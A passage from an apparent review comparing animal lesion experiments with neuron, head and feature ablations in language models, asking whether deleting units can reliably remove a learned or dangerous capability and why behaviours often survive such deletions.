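The last two checks show that the dead neurons were necessary for one particular memory but not for learning to fear a tone. Retraining cannot show that the memory was completely erased, because a single pairing of tone and shock can produce a strong memory. A mouse that kept some trace of the old memory might not relearn noticeably faster than a mouse that kept none.

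The researchers killed a small but not tiny number of neurons. Josselyn estimates that an early version of the virus reached roughly 15% of lateral amygdala neurons, while *CREB regulates spine density of lateral amygdala neurons*, a later study, gives about 8 to 10%. The researchers had also steered the memory into these cells before the mouse learned anything. Finding and deleting a memory that formed without such help would be harder, and a developer working with a finished language model faces this harder task.

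*The first two decades of CREB-memory research* describes an experiment from another laboratory, in which Yu Zhou and colleagues silenced high-CREB neurons instead of killing them. They gave the neurons a receptor that allowed an injected peptide to silence them. The mice remembered the tone poorly while the peptide was acting, and normally in tests without it. Silencing the cells had temporarily suppressed the memory, whereas killing them appears to have removed most of it. *Exploring the memory* describes later work by Hsiang and colleagues, who killed or silenced high-CREB neurons to study the memory of cues that mice associate with cocaine.

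### Skills that survive without motor cortex

Most neuroscientists assumed that motor cortex, the part of the cortex most closely tied to movement, stored learned skills. Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015), in *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing*, tested this in rats. A thirsty rat earned water by pressing a lever twice, with 700 milliseconds between the presses. The rats needed 10,000 to 15,000 trials to master this, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Creatures of habit* (2015), and each one found its own way of filling the interval, such as scratching the wall. Because these routines were distinctive, the researchers could check whether a rat was using its old skill or had found a new solution.

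The researchers then destroyed motor cortex on both sides of the brain, one side at a time. After a break of up to 10 days, the rats went back to the lever and performed their old routines unchanged on the first day of training. The lecture slides *neural circuits underlying motor skill learning and execution* (Ölveczky, 2015), from the laboratory that ran the study, report a significant effect in only 1 of 11 rats. By contrast, none of the 11 rats that lost motor cortex before training learned the task, even though some trained for months. The researchers concluded that motor cortex helps deeper brain structures learn the skill, which those structures can then perform alone.

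This result does not extend to every skill. Kawai's dissertation, *The role of motor cortex in the acquisition and production* (2014), found that rats trained to make precise joystick movements did worse after the same kind of lesion. *A robust role for motor cortex* (Lopes, Nogueira and colleagues, 2023) found that rats without motor cortex struggled when an obstacle course changed unexpectedly, although such rats keep most of their learned movements.

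Whether a lesion abolishes a behaviour can also depend on what else the animal has learned. Mizes, Lindsey and colleagues (2024), in *The role of motor cortex in motor sequence execution*, taught rats to press three levers in order. Six rats practised one fixed sequence until it was automatic, and five of them regained their earlier performance within days of losing motor cortex. Seven others followed lights that signalled a new sequence every few trials. After the lesion, their success rate was statistically indistinguishable from chance, about 1 in 12, and it had not returned to normal a month later. Rats that practised a fixed sequence alongside the changing ones needed motor cortex even for the fixed sequence.

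The lever-pressing skill did depend on neurons outside the cortex. In *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022) permanently silenced neurons that run from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to one part of the striatum, which is involved in habits and movement. Trained rats lost their individual routines and reverted to simple presses that were similar across rats. Extended retraining did not restore the skill. Silencing the neurons that run from motor cortex to the same part of the striatum did not affect trained rats, but it prevented untrained rats from learning the task.

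Wolff and colleagues also injected the striatum with a drug that leaves neurons alive but is thought to reverse the strengthening of connections between them. Performance dropped to about the level of a beginner. The rats needed about 24,700 trials to regain their former level, while untreated rats had needed about 18,600 to master the task from scratch. The two figures use different criteria for success, but they suggest that little of the old skill was left to speed up relearning. This experiment is the animal equivalent of a retraining test on a language model.

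### Sudden silencing and permanent lesions

Kawai and colleagues waited days before testing their rats, and the delay mattered. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, trained five rats on the same lever task and then injected a small area of motor cortex with muscimol, a drug that quietens neurons for a few hours. The rats' performance collapsed in a session that began an hour and a half later, although the drug reached far less tissue than the earlier lesions had destroyed. One rat took part in both experiments. It did badly under the lowest dose of muscimol, then later lost its motor cortex and performed normally 10 days after the operation.

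Otchy and colleagues found the same two results in songbirds, where they could also look for the cause. A zebra finch's song depends on a brain area called HVC, which receives input from a smaller area called Nif. When the researchers silenced Nif with muscimol in five adult birds, the birds' song resembled the babbling of a young finch. Five birds with permanent Nif lesions sang almost normally when they resumed singing two days after the lesions.

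To see what happened in those two days, the team destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of it, HVC activity fell sharply at once, and some of the first songs were badly degraded. Both the song and the activity recovered over the next few days. HVC had apparently depended on Nif's usual input to keep its activity in the normal range, and then adjusted to the loss. Otchy and colleagues call such an input "permissive", as opposed to an "instructive" one, which supplies information necessary for the behaviour.

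*Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* points out that when an animal recovers from a permanent lesion, either the lost area was never directly involved or another area has compensated for it. The rats probably did not relearn the task, because they had no chance to practise it between the lesion and their first test, and they resumed their old individual routines. Other forms of compensation remain possible. In *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015), Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of controlling neurons with light, said the mismatch did not surprise him, because any single manipulation may give only partial information.

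Recovery can take much longer than a few days. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in songbirds' HVC. The birds' songs were disrupted and took 30 to 90 days to return close to the original, and some HVC activity remained abnormal afterwards. An experimenter who tested these birds only in the first month could have wrongly concluded that the song was permanently lost.

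The timing of the test may also explain part of a disagreement about motor cortex. *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement* (2015) concluded that cortical activity was necessary and sufficient for a trained reach-and-grasp movement. That study inhibited the cortex suddenly and briefly. It also tested grasping, which requires dexterity, and even Ölveczky's group accepts that dexterous movements need motor cortex. Either difference could explain why its conclusion was the opposite of the rat study's.

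An ablation in a language model resembles the sudden kind of silencing, because researchers usually measure its effect in the same run. If the model fails, the deleted unit may have carried the information, or later layers may only have depended on the unit's usual output. The finches recovered over the following days, but a model with fixed weights cannot regain the behaviour unless someone trains it further.

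### How much tissue the experimenters removed

None of these experiments targeted a single neuron like the Mauthner cell, so they cannot show whether removing one would erase a learned behaviour. Lashley and Kawai's group removed regions of cortex, the eyeblink researchers removed a small nucleus, and the fear-memory and thalamus studies targeted populations of cells. The experiments do contradict the idea, which Lashley's work encouraged, that a learned behaviour is spread so widely that only massive damage can remove it.

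Killing the neurons with high CREB levels removed most of the fear memory, but killing a similar number of other neurons in the same part of the brain did not, so which neurons were killed mattered more than how many. An experimenter who had killed only the other neurons would have concluded that the memory was too widely distributed to delete.

Removing parts one at a time can be similarly misleading. Monkeys have two brain areas that can each trigger rapid eye movements, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus. *Methods matter* reports that permanently removing either one impairs these movements only briefly, while removing both causes a lasting deficit.

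## Why a behaviour can survive the loss of a part

The monkeys that lost one of two eye-movement areas were soon moving their eyes again. Most obviously, the two areas may do the same job, so that either is enough. The surgeons may also have left some of the removed area behind, or the other area may have taken on new work during the recovery. A developer who deletes part of a language model and finds that a dangerous capability remains faces the same uncertainty. A more thorough deletion would remove anything left of that part, but it would not remove a second route to the capability, whether the model already had it or learned it in later training.

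### Four explanations and their tests

Sometimes a behaviour survives because the part had nothing to do with it. An experimenter can make this unlikely by showing beforehand that activating the part promotes the behaviour. Four explanations then remain:

| Explanation | Behaviour just after the removal | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the part is still there | Survives | Removing the remnant stops the behaviour |
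| A parallel route was already carrying the behaviour | Survives | The other route was active before the removal and contributes the same amount afterwards |
| Other parts changed their effect at once | Survives | Their contribution changes on the same input, before any learning |
| The system learned a new route | Fails, then returns | The behaviour stays away if the experimenter prevents learning |

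Experimenters easily overlook a remnant, as they did with the Mauthner cell's surviving axon. In a language model, zero ablation removes all of a neuron's own output, but if the real target is a feature that many neurons carry, deleting one neuron removes only a small share of it. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes such a case in a language model with logic-like units. One unit separated function words, such as "the", from content words, and ablating it barely changed the model's predictions. Removing the corresponding direction from the whole layer's output did 148 times as much harm as removing a random direction of the same size. The other neurons count as remnants if the experimenter meant to remove the feature, but as parallel routes if the target was the single neuron.

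*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses an example from philosophy to distinguish parallel routes from backups. In overdetermination, which corresponds to parallel routes, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would break it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so a test that removes one throw at a time would find that neither mattered. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if she had not thrown. Billy's rock is like a backup part, which matters only when another part is missing.

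To detect a backup, an experimenter has to compare what the other parts contribute before and after the removal. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) does this for language models with two measurements. The direct effect is what a layer's own output adds to the model's answer. The total effect is how much the answer changes when the researcher ablates the layer and lets all later layers respond. If the total effect is smaller than the direct effect, later layers have made up for some of the loss.

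Such a result could also occur without a dormant part switching on. A later part may have been counteracting the ablated one all along, and this effect would shrink once the ablated part's signal was gone. Ahmad and colleagues test the two explanations by weakening the signal in steps. The response of a dormant part should stay flat until the signal falls below some level and then rise, while a constant counteracting effect should change in proportion to the signal. They mostly found proportional change, though chiefly in one kind of task, judging statements true or false.

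Animals' brains can also respond immediately when neurons are silenced, but the response does not always preserve the behaviour. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes work by Trouche and colleagues, who marked the 6% of neurons in one part of the hippocampus that had been active while the animals were in a place where they received cocaine. When the researchers silenced these neurons with light, other neurons that had been quiet became active, and the animals lost their preference for the place.

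An experimenter can tell a learned route from one that already existed by testing the animal before it has time to adapt. *Methods matter* describes a version of the monkey experiment that did this, in which researchers numbed the superior colliculus with a local anaesthetic and electrically stimulated the frontal eye field. If the frontal eye field had an independent route to the eye muscles, the stimulation should have worked as usual. Instead, it moved the eyes in only about half of the cases, and where they landed varied more than usual. *Methods matter* interprets this to mean that one area can compensate for the other, but only after a delay. This is plausible but not certain, since sudden silencing can also disturb healthy areas downstream, as it did in the zebra finches.

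The brain can have time to adapt even when part of it is silenced only temporarily. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* reports that silencing part of a visual area with light changed monkeys' judgements of motion, but that the effect disappeared over two time scales. Averaging over the whole experiment might have hidden the effect.

Recovery can also combine an existing route with new learning. In *Simulating lesion-dependent functional recovery mechanisms*, Sajid, Holmes and colleagues (2021) built a computer model of a person repeating words, with a preferred system and a less practised alternative. When they disconnected the preferred system completely, the alternative took over. Partial damage to both systems did much more lasting harm, partly because it made it hard to tell which system would work better. The simulation shows how a larger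 lesion could do less harm than a smaller one, but it does not show that this happens in patients.

Learning is easier to rule out in a language model than in an animal, because the model's weights stay fixed unless someone trains it again. New learning therefore cannot explain any behaviour that survives on the first run after an ablation.

Removing two parts together is the natural test for a parallel route, but it can mislead if the removal also damages something else. In early experiments on monkeys, removing either the amygdala or the hippocampus only slightly impaired memory for objects, while removing both impaired it severely. This suggested that each structure could compensate for the loss of the other. However, according to *Methods matter*, the surgeons had damaged neighbouring cortex to reach the two structures, and later work traced the deficit to that damage. When researchers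 destroyed both structures with a toxin that spared this cortex, the monkeys' memory was normal. A double ablation in a language model needs a similar check, such as testing whether ablating random pairs of units does as much harm.

### Three units that single removals miss

Suppose three units contribute 3, 2 and 2 to a total, and a behaviour occurs whenever the total is at least 4. Removing the largest unit lowers the total from 7 to 4, and removing either of the others lowers it to 5, so the behaviour survives the loss of any one unit. Losing any two stops it, because the total falls to 3 or less. An experimenter who removed the units one at a time would report that each was unnecessary, although the behaviour depends wholly on these units. Activating them one at a time would also mislead, because none reaches 4 alone.

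Whether a unit is necessary depends on how hard the test is, as it did for the fish's escapes. The largest unit becomes necessary if a harder version of the behaviour needs a total of 5, and all three become necessary if it needs 6.

Recording the total, instead of only whether the behaviour occurs, would reveal all three units, because removing any one of them lowers the total by 2 or 3. Mueller grants that causes in neural networks often add up like this, so an experimenter can measure the effect of each. The method fails where the output levels off. If a total of 4 already produces nearly the full response, going from 7 to 4 barely changes the response.

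Another approach is to restore parts as well as remove them. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe the links inside a model as logic gates. An AND gate needs all of its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER gate sums them. Researchers can start from a normal run and corrupt one link at a time. This reveals the inputs of an AND gate but misses those of an OR gate, because the remaining inputs keep it working. If they instead start from a corrupted run and restore one link at a time, they find the OR gate's inputs but miss the AND gate's. Both procedures reveal an ADDER gate.

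Chen and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Removing one link from an OR gate had little effect on the model's predictions. For AND gates, removing one link did about as much damage as removing two.

In the three-unit example, neither procedure would reveal that the behaviour depends on the units if the experimenter recorded only success or failure. Removing one unit from the full set does not stop the behaviour, and restoring one unit to an empty set does not start it. To detect the dependence, the experimenter would have to use a graded measurement or test two units at once.

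The time needed to test units together grows quickly with the size of the group. A set of 10,000 neurons contains about 50 million pairs and about 167 billion groups of three. At a thousand tests a second, the pairs would take about 14 hours and the groups of three more than five years. The number of possible groups of every size is 2 to the power of 10,000, which has more than 3,000 digits.

Mueller suggests greedy search as a compromise. The experimenter removes the unit with the largest effect, then looks for the next one while keeping the first removed. In the example, once that unit is gone, each of the other two becomes necessary, so a second round of single removals finds them. The first step still requires a unit whose removal has a measurable effect, and a wrong choice early on can misdirect the rest of the search.

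If researchers already have a small group of candidate neurons, they can test every combination. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* did this for six neurons tied to the word "an" before a vowel. The researchers ablated nearly all the other neurons in the same six layers, then tried all 64 combinations of the six on 100 prompts. With any one of the six removed, the model's predictions differed from the original by only 0.06 to 0.07, on a scale where 0 means no change. The researchers call this "redundant voting", in which neurons make unequal but partly interchangeable contributions. In the same model, the group that copies earlier text depended on one particular neuron, and removing it raised the difference from 0.05 to 7.37.

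*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports an even sharper threshold in two small Llama models. Each had four critical neurons, and masking any one, two or three of them did only mild damage. Masking all four multiplied perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by a factor of up to 100,000 to 1,000,000. These neurons support language in general, so the result mainly shows that ablating two or three neurons together can still miss their importance, rather than how to delete one capability. Ablating attention heads one at a time can also miss their importance. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ablated heads involved in copying earlier text, both separately and as a larger group, and treats a difference between the group's effect and the sum of the separate effects as a sign of redundancy.

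### Redundancy and degeneracy

In 2001 the biologists Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally distinguished two ways that several parts can support one function. They used "redundancy" for identical parts and "degeneracy" for different parts that produce the same effect. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* illustrates redundancy with a boat that has two engines and degeneracy with one that has sails and oars. Language model researchers usually call both redundancy.

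The distinction matters because different parts seldom work equally well in every situation. For example, a boat can't use its sails in a calm or its oars without a rower. *Networked buffering*, a paper on robustness in complex systems, defines degenerate parts as those that respond alike under some conditions but not others. The Mauthner cell and its homologues fit this definition because the homologues can drive some strong escapes but not the fastest ones.

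Mueller describes a hypothetical language model in which one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both make the model more likely to name a country. The two neurons would look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions, but ablating one of them could still cause a clear loss on a wider set.

A behaviour that survives an ablation does not prove redundancy or degeneracy, because a remnant of the removed part or later learning could also have preserved it. *Degeneracy in hippocampal physiology and plasticity* argues that a system may be degenerate even if removing a gene abolishes a behaviour, because a degenerate system need not make up for every loss. For instance, two animals might produce the same behaviour with different mixtures of components, without either being able to change its mixture after an injury.

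Removing parts in combination is more informative than removing one at a time. According to *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference*, a hallmark of degeneracy is that a function is lost only after particular combinations of lesions. But two identical parts would give the same result, because the behaviour would survive until both were gone. To tell redundancy from degeneracy, an experimenter has to compare the parts. This is hard with neurons in a brain, but a researcher can read a model's weights and check whether two neurons respond to the same inputs and add the same pattern to the residual stream.

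### From the fish to a language model

The inference from fish to language models is an argument by analogy. It assumes that similar pressures produce backups in both networks, and that the removed units and the behaviours are comparable.

Animals suffer injuries and carry faulty genes, so evolution can favour a spare part that helps them survive damage. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains a language model, adjusts the weights to reduce errors in predicting text. A part that helps only when another is missing doesn't reduce errors in an intact network, so training does not directly favour it. Dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, is an exception. But McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout, so some backups must have another origin. They may be a by-product of training that spreads a useful signal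 over many neurons.

The fish did not evolve a full backup for the Mauthner cell. Hecker and colleagues conclude that vital functions can depend on individual neurons, even in complex brains. They suggest that evolved mechanisms instead protect the cell by keeping its axon alive and connected after severe injury.

Biological and artificial networks may still produce similar results. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes overdetermination, in which several parts each suffice to cause the same effect, as ubiquitous in both. In 2024 Mueller was more cautious, noting that nobody had yet shown fully redundant parts of a large language model causing the same effect at once. The six neurons that tolerate any single loss come close to such a case. But even if overdetermination is common, it does not necessarily protect a given behaviour, as the critical neuron in the copying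 group shows.

Neurons in a fish are a poor match for units in a language model, because researchers choose what counts as a unit in a model but not in a fish. If the survival of a behaviour depends on that choice, a developer cannot use results from the fish to predict whether a model's behaviour will survive the removal of a unit.

The fish's smaller neurons have thin axons that conduct too slowly for the fastest escape, which is the most likely physical reason why nothing replaced the Mauthner cell. This limit does not apply to a language model, which passes every token through the same layers, so a substitute neuron in the same layer takes no longer than the original. In this respect, the fish evidence may make a model's behaviours look easier to delete than they are. However, a dangerous capability such as writing attack code involves many steps, and losing any essential one could make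 the whole task fail.

The escape is also innate, whereas a model learns everything it does, and the lesion studies of learned behaviour did not remove single neurons.

The last difference makes the analogy less necessary. A researcher can run two identical copies of a model on the same text, ablate a unit in one, and attribute any difference to the ablation. The closest Hecker and colleagues could come was to compare escapes to the left and right in the same fish. The researcher can also test every neuron in turn and retrain as many copies as the budget allows. There are still too many combinations of neurons to test them all, but studying the fish does not help with that problem.

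The fish result can therefore only provide hypotheses about language models. It would be a weak basis for a forecast even if the networks were more alike, because it includes both a lasting loss and a case of survival. The three-unit example is a better reason to distrust a single ablation, since its arithmetic applies to any network. The fish result does suggest that a deletion may leave a weaker version of a capability, and that a capability that seems to survive may depend on a remnant of the deleted part. Researchers can test both ideas directly in the model.

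## Ablating neurons, heads and features in trained language models

The first known case of a language model compensating for an ablation was in GPT-2 Small, on a sentence about Mary and John that the model should complete with "Mary". As Rushing and Nanda recount in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), a team led by Kevin Wang traced the answer to a few attention heads, which it called name mover heads because they copy the name to the end of the sentence. When the team ablated them, other heads in later layers, which it called backup name mover heads, copied the name instead.

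Wang's team suspected that dropout caused the backups, but McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. In each run they replaced the output of one layer of attention heads with that layer's output on a different prompt, a method called resample ablation. When they ablated layer 18 in one example, layer 20 added more to the model's preferred answer than before, while the other attention layers barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

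The late layers of artificial neurons also compensated. They normally lowered the score of the model's preferred answer, but lowered it less after an attention layer that promoted that answer was removed. In the middle of the network, where the effect was strongest, the two forms of compensation together restored about 70% of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues had no firm explanation for why training would produce this. They conjectured that training itself might occasionally break parts of the network, so a network that tolerates such failures would learn better.

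A layer contains many heads, so the Chinchilla result does not show what happens when a model loses only one. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads, using ordinary text instead of selected facts. They measured the logit of the correct next token, the raw score that a model converts into a probability. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to this logit, but ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2. The rest of the model has made up the other 0.3, an amount they call self-repair.

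Models showed self-repair, making up for some of the loss when a head was removed, for many heads in the later layers of several model families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama. The repair was seldom complete, and it varied widely from word to word even for the same head. The model made up for almost none of the loss on some words and predicted others better without the head.

Some of this self-repair comes from the way the model rescales the residual stream. Before turning the stream into logits, the model divides it by a measure of its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else in it slightly larger, including what other parts contribute to the right answer. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they treat the number as a rough guide. How often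 the stream shrinks depends on the method of ablation. For one head in a small Pythia model, they found that on the words where the head mattered most, the stream shrank every time under zero ablation, 99% of the time under mean ablation and 91% of the time under resample ablation.

Self-repair also comes from neurons that normally counteract the head. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7. Deleting the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the last layer made up for at least a tenth of one head's contribution in more than 40% of cases. Which neuron compensated most depended on the text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the words.

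Neither mechanism requires a component that works only when another fails. Even the backup heads of GPT-2 Small sometimes copy names in ordinary text when nothing has been ablated. Rushing and Nanda speculate that each layer may correct whatever errors remain in a provisional answer held in the residual stream. A later head would then do a job only if no earlier head had already done it. They also mention evidence against this idea: the heads that copy repeated passages do not seem to benefit from self-repair. They concluded that self-repair was too erratic to have one clear explanation.

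### Counterweights and the dose formula

Ahmad and colleagues instead attribute compensation to the constant counteracting effect described earlier, which an ablation merely relieves. To test this, they asked four language models whether short factual statements were true. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. For each model, they kept the 478 to 598 pairs it judged correctly and measured the gap between the logits of words such as "True" and "False".

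In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. The researchers replaced these neurons' activations with their values on the partner statement, which is a full swap, and measured how much support for the right answer remained. The totals below add the logit gap on a true statement to the gap on a false one:

| Model | Main neurons | Support before the swap | Support after the swap | Share lost |
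|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 7.78 | 3.67 | 52.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 9.50 | 4.38 | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 18.76 | 8.46 | 54.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 11.59 | 5.03 | 56.6% |

That is a very large share for one or two neurons out of hundreds of thousands. Yet on average the models still favoured the right answer when their most important neurons carried the signal for the wrong one. These neurons therefore strongly influence the answer but are not strictly necessary for getting it right.

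The researchers then turned to later parts of each model. They picked neurons and other directions whose weights raise or lower the scores of words about truth and falsehood. To find what a direction contributed, they swapped its own activation and measured how far support for the right answer fell. They repeated this at several doses λ of the main neurons' signal, from 1 for the intact model to −1 for the full swap and beyond. For most directions, the contribution *E* followed a straight line:

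*E* = own + γ × λ

Here "own" is what the direction contributes independently of the main neurons' signal, and γ (gamma) is how much that signal changes the direction's contribution. The researchers use the term "counterweight" for a direction with a negative γ, which works against the main neurons, and "relay" for one with a positive γ, which passes their signal on.

Suppose a counterweight has own = 0.5 and γ = −2. It can be compared with a true backup, which contributes nothing until the main signal has gone. All the numbers in this table are invented:

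| Dose λ | Counterweight (0.5 − 2λ) | True backup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact model) | −1.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 (no main signal) | 0.5 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| −1 (full swap) | 2.5 | 2.5 |

At λ = 1, before any ablation, the counterweight already shifts the verdict by 1.5 in the wrong direction. Each half-step reduction in the main signal raises the counterweight's contribution by 1. The ablation doesn't switch anything on, because γ is the same before and after it. An experimenter who compared only the intact model with the full swap would see both parts end at 2.5 and might call both backups, but testing the doses in between would distinguish them.

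The main neurons could influence 81 of the later directions, and 68 of these had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays, although the proportions might differ among directions with no obvious link to truth. To check that the relationship was linear, the researchers fitted a straight line at λ = 1, 0 and −1 and used it to predict the contributions at the half-steps. The median error was 9% of a direction's range. The response levelled off beyond a full swap, so the formula holds only within the normal range of the main neurons' activations.

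Later directions tended to have steeper slopes when their input weights closely matched the pattern that a main neuron adds to the stream (rank correlation 0.73), as one would expect if the connection had existed all along. However, this match predicted a direction's effect in the intact model about as well as it predicted the slope, so it is stronger evidence for a connection than for the exact formula.

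Ahmad and colleagues also returned to GPT-2 Small. Their method could be applied to ten heads in the name-copying task, and seven of them followed the formula, all as counterweights. On this view, much of the apparent backup behaviour came from existing opposition being lifted. But the other three heads did not fit, and the main experiment covered only one type of question with a one-word answer. It is still unknown whether the formula also describes longer tasks, such as writing a program.

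If Ahmad and colleagues are right, this kind of compensation is limited, because when the main signal disappears, a counterweight restores only what it had been subtracting in response to that signal (2 in the invented example). The verdict probably survived the swap mainly because other parts of the model already carried some of the same information. In three of the four models, the main neurons themselves partly duplicated each other. When the researchers changed only one neuron of a pair, the other kept sending its signal, and the later directions responded less than when both changed.

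### Behaviours without a backup

Some behaviours disappear when researchers ablate a small part of a model. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied animacy, the distinction between living agents and inanimate things. "The bridge was inspected by the" should end with a person, such as an engineer, while "The bridge was flooded by the" should end with something like a storm. In four models, including GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 3B, the researchers ranked the connections between components by their estimated effect on the model's choice between animate and inanimate endings. A connection carries the output of one component to one later component, so ablating it leaves the first component's other connections intact.

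Ablating the 20 highest-ranked connections left less than 6% of the models' normal preference for the right kind of word, and accuracy fell from 100% to between 2 and 11%. The effect depended on which connections were ablated. When the researchers ablated other sets of 20, drawn from the next 180 in the ranking, even the most harmful set left 58% of the preference.

Punzo and colleagues then searched for a backup. In each model they removed a circuit, a set of connections that could produce at least 85% of the preference by itself, and repeated their search in what remained. The best replacement restored less than 0.1% of the preference. In three of the models the circuit contained 7 to 13% of all connections, so the lack of a replacement is not very surprising. They also found no strong replacement after removing only the top 20 connections, which is better evidence against a backup.

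Punzo and colleagues' method may have made a backup hard to see. To ablate a connection, they replaced its activity with the activity from the partner sentence, so a backup would have had to outweigh a false signal as well as replace the missing one. One of the most important connections runs from the input to the first layer of neurons, which seems to prepare information about the verb for later layers. If that layer receives the wrong verb, any backups in later layers may receive the wrong information too. Punzo and colleagues also caution that a backup could involve too many connections for their search to find.

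When the researchers changed both the sentences and the possible answers, the circuits alone scored between 5 and 52%, while the complete models scored between 84 and 94%, so other parts of the models must help them handle animacy in other settings. A deletion that erases a behaviour on one test might leave it largely intact on a test with different wording.

The most dramatic losses appear in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, the study in which two small Llama models collapsed only after the researchers had masked all four of their critical neurons. The researchers found such a group in each of the 21 models they examined, with between 3 and 45 neurons. In Qwen2.5-72B, masking three of its roughly 1.1 billion neurons raised perplexity from about 10 to about 22,000. (The abstract gives an increase of up to 20 orders of magnitude for a 72-billion-parameter model, but in the detailed results that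 figure belongs to the much smaller Gemma-7B.)

A learned behaviour can collapse abruptly as neurons are masked. When researchers masked one critical neuron in a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the model gave "Paris" as the capital of France with a probability of 74%. The probability fell to 46% when they masked two critical neurons and to 0.0005% when they masked three.

The researchers tested three of the largest models after an ablation like this, using seven benchmarks that covered science, mathematics, programming, factual questions and following instructions, among other things. All three models scored zero on every benchmark. The ablation stopped them from helping anyone build a weapon only by leaving them unable to do anything useful.

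The researchers' search method partly explains this, because it looked for neurons whose removal causes general damage. They added noise to a text, ranked the neurons by how much their activations changed, and masked them in that order until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. They also used zero ablation, so some of the collapse may come from putting the network in an abnormal state rather than from missing information.

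Even so, the result shows that a language model cannot always make up for the loss of a few neurons. It also shows that a model can seem resilient only because the researcher masked the wrong ones. When the team ranked neurons by activation size or by a standard measure of sensitivity, masking as many as 1,000 of them raised perplexity only modestly.

Before claiming to have removed one capability, a developer therefore needs to repeat the same task after ablating random units, to check whether the choice of units mattered. The developer also needs to test a range of other tasks after the real ablation, to check whether the rest of the model still works.

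### Single features and groups of features

Deleting a single feature can have very little effect, although it ought to be more selective than deleting a neuron because each feature tends to stand for one thing. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this in a network that recognises aircraft in photographs, not in a language model. Sharma trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features and picked eight that responded to recognisable parts, such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. Sharma then set each feature to zero across the whole image in the 50 cases where it was most active. The network did not change its answer in any of these 400 tests.

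The features did contribute to the answers, since deleting one lowered the logit of the right answer by 0.098 on average, while deleting a random feature had almost no effect. As in the earlier example of three units that add up to a total, the effect was too small to show in a count of changed answers. Sharma also blurred the part of the picture that had activated the feature, along with its surroundings. This lowered the logit by 4.5 and changed 22% of the answers, while blurring a random area of the same size changed 4.5% of them. The network did use that part of the picture, but probably through many features at once.

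Deleting several features together can have a far larger effect. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. In one task, the prompt assigns an answer word to each of several sets of trigger words. For example, if "produce" and "smell" stand for "find", the model should answer "find" when both words appear in a jumble of others. The researchers kept only the examples the model answered correctly and looked for features that were active at the end of at least 90% of the prompts.

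With one type of autoencoder they found nine such features, and ablating all nine together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. When they ablated nine random features with similar levels of activity, accuracy averaged 93.6% over 20 trials. This is good evidence that the group matters, but it doesn't show that each feature does. Two of the nine might account for nearly all of the drop, or any five might be enough to keep accuracy high. The contrast with Sharma's result also has several possible causes, because the experiments used different kinds of network and chose features differently.

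The result is also one of the strongest of the 12 that Hoang and colleagues report, from four tasks and three types of autoencoder. The largest drop in accuracy was 82 points and the smallest 4.3. Even on the trigger-word task, the effect depended heavily on the type of autoencoder. The types differ in how they keep the number of active features low:

| Type of autoencoder | Features ablated | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy after ablating random features |
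|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 25 | 76.5% | 93.4% |
| TopK | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Matryoshka Batch TopK | 14 | 19.9% | 94.7% |

All three autoencoders describe the same layer of the same model. A researcher who had only the ReLU autoencoder could have deleted 25 features, seen the model still succeed three times out of four, and concluded that the model had backups. The other two autoencoders show that the model depended heavily on this layer's activity.

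The nine features are probably not specific to the trigger-word task. The overlap that Hoang and colleagues report implies that four of them were also among the five features selected for a task of copying earlier text, so ablating all nine would probably impair copying too. But none of the nine was among the 2,828 features that the researchers linked to facts about cities and countries, so ablating them may leave that knowledge largely intact.

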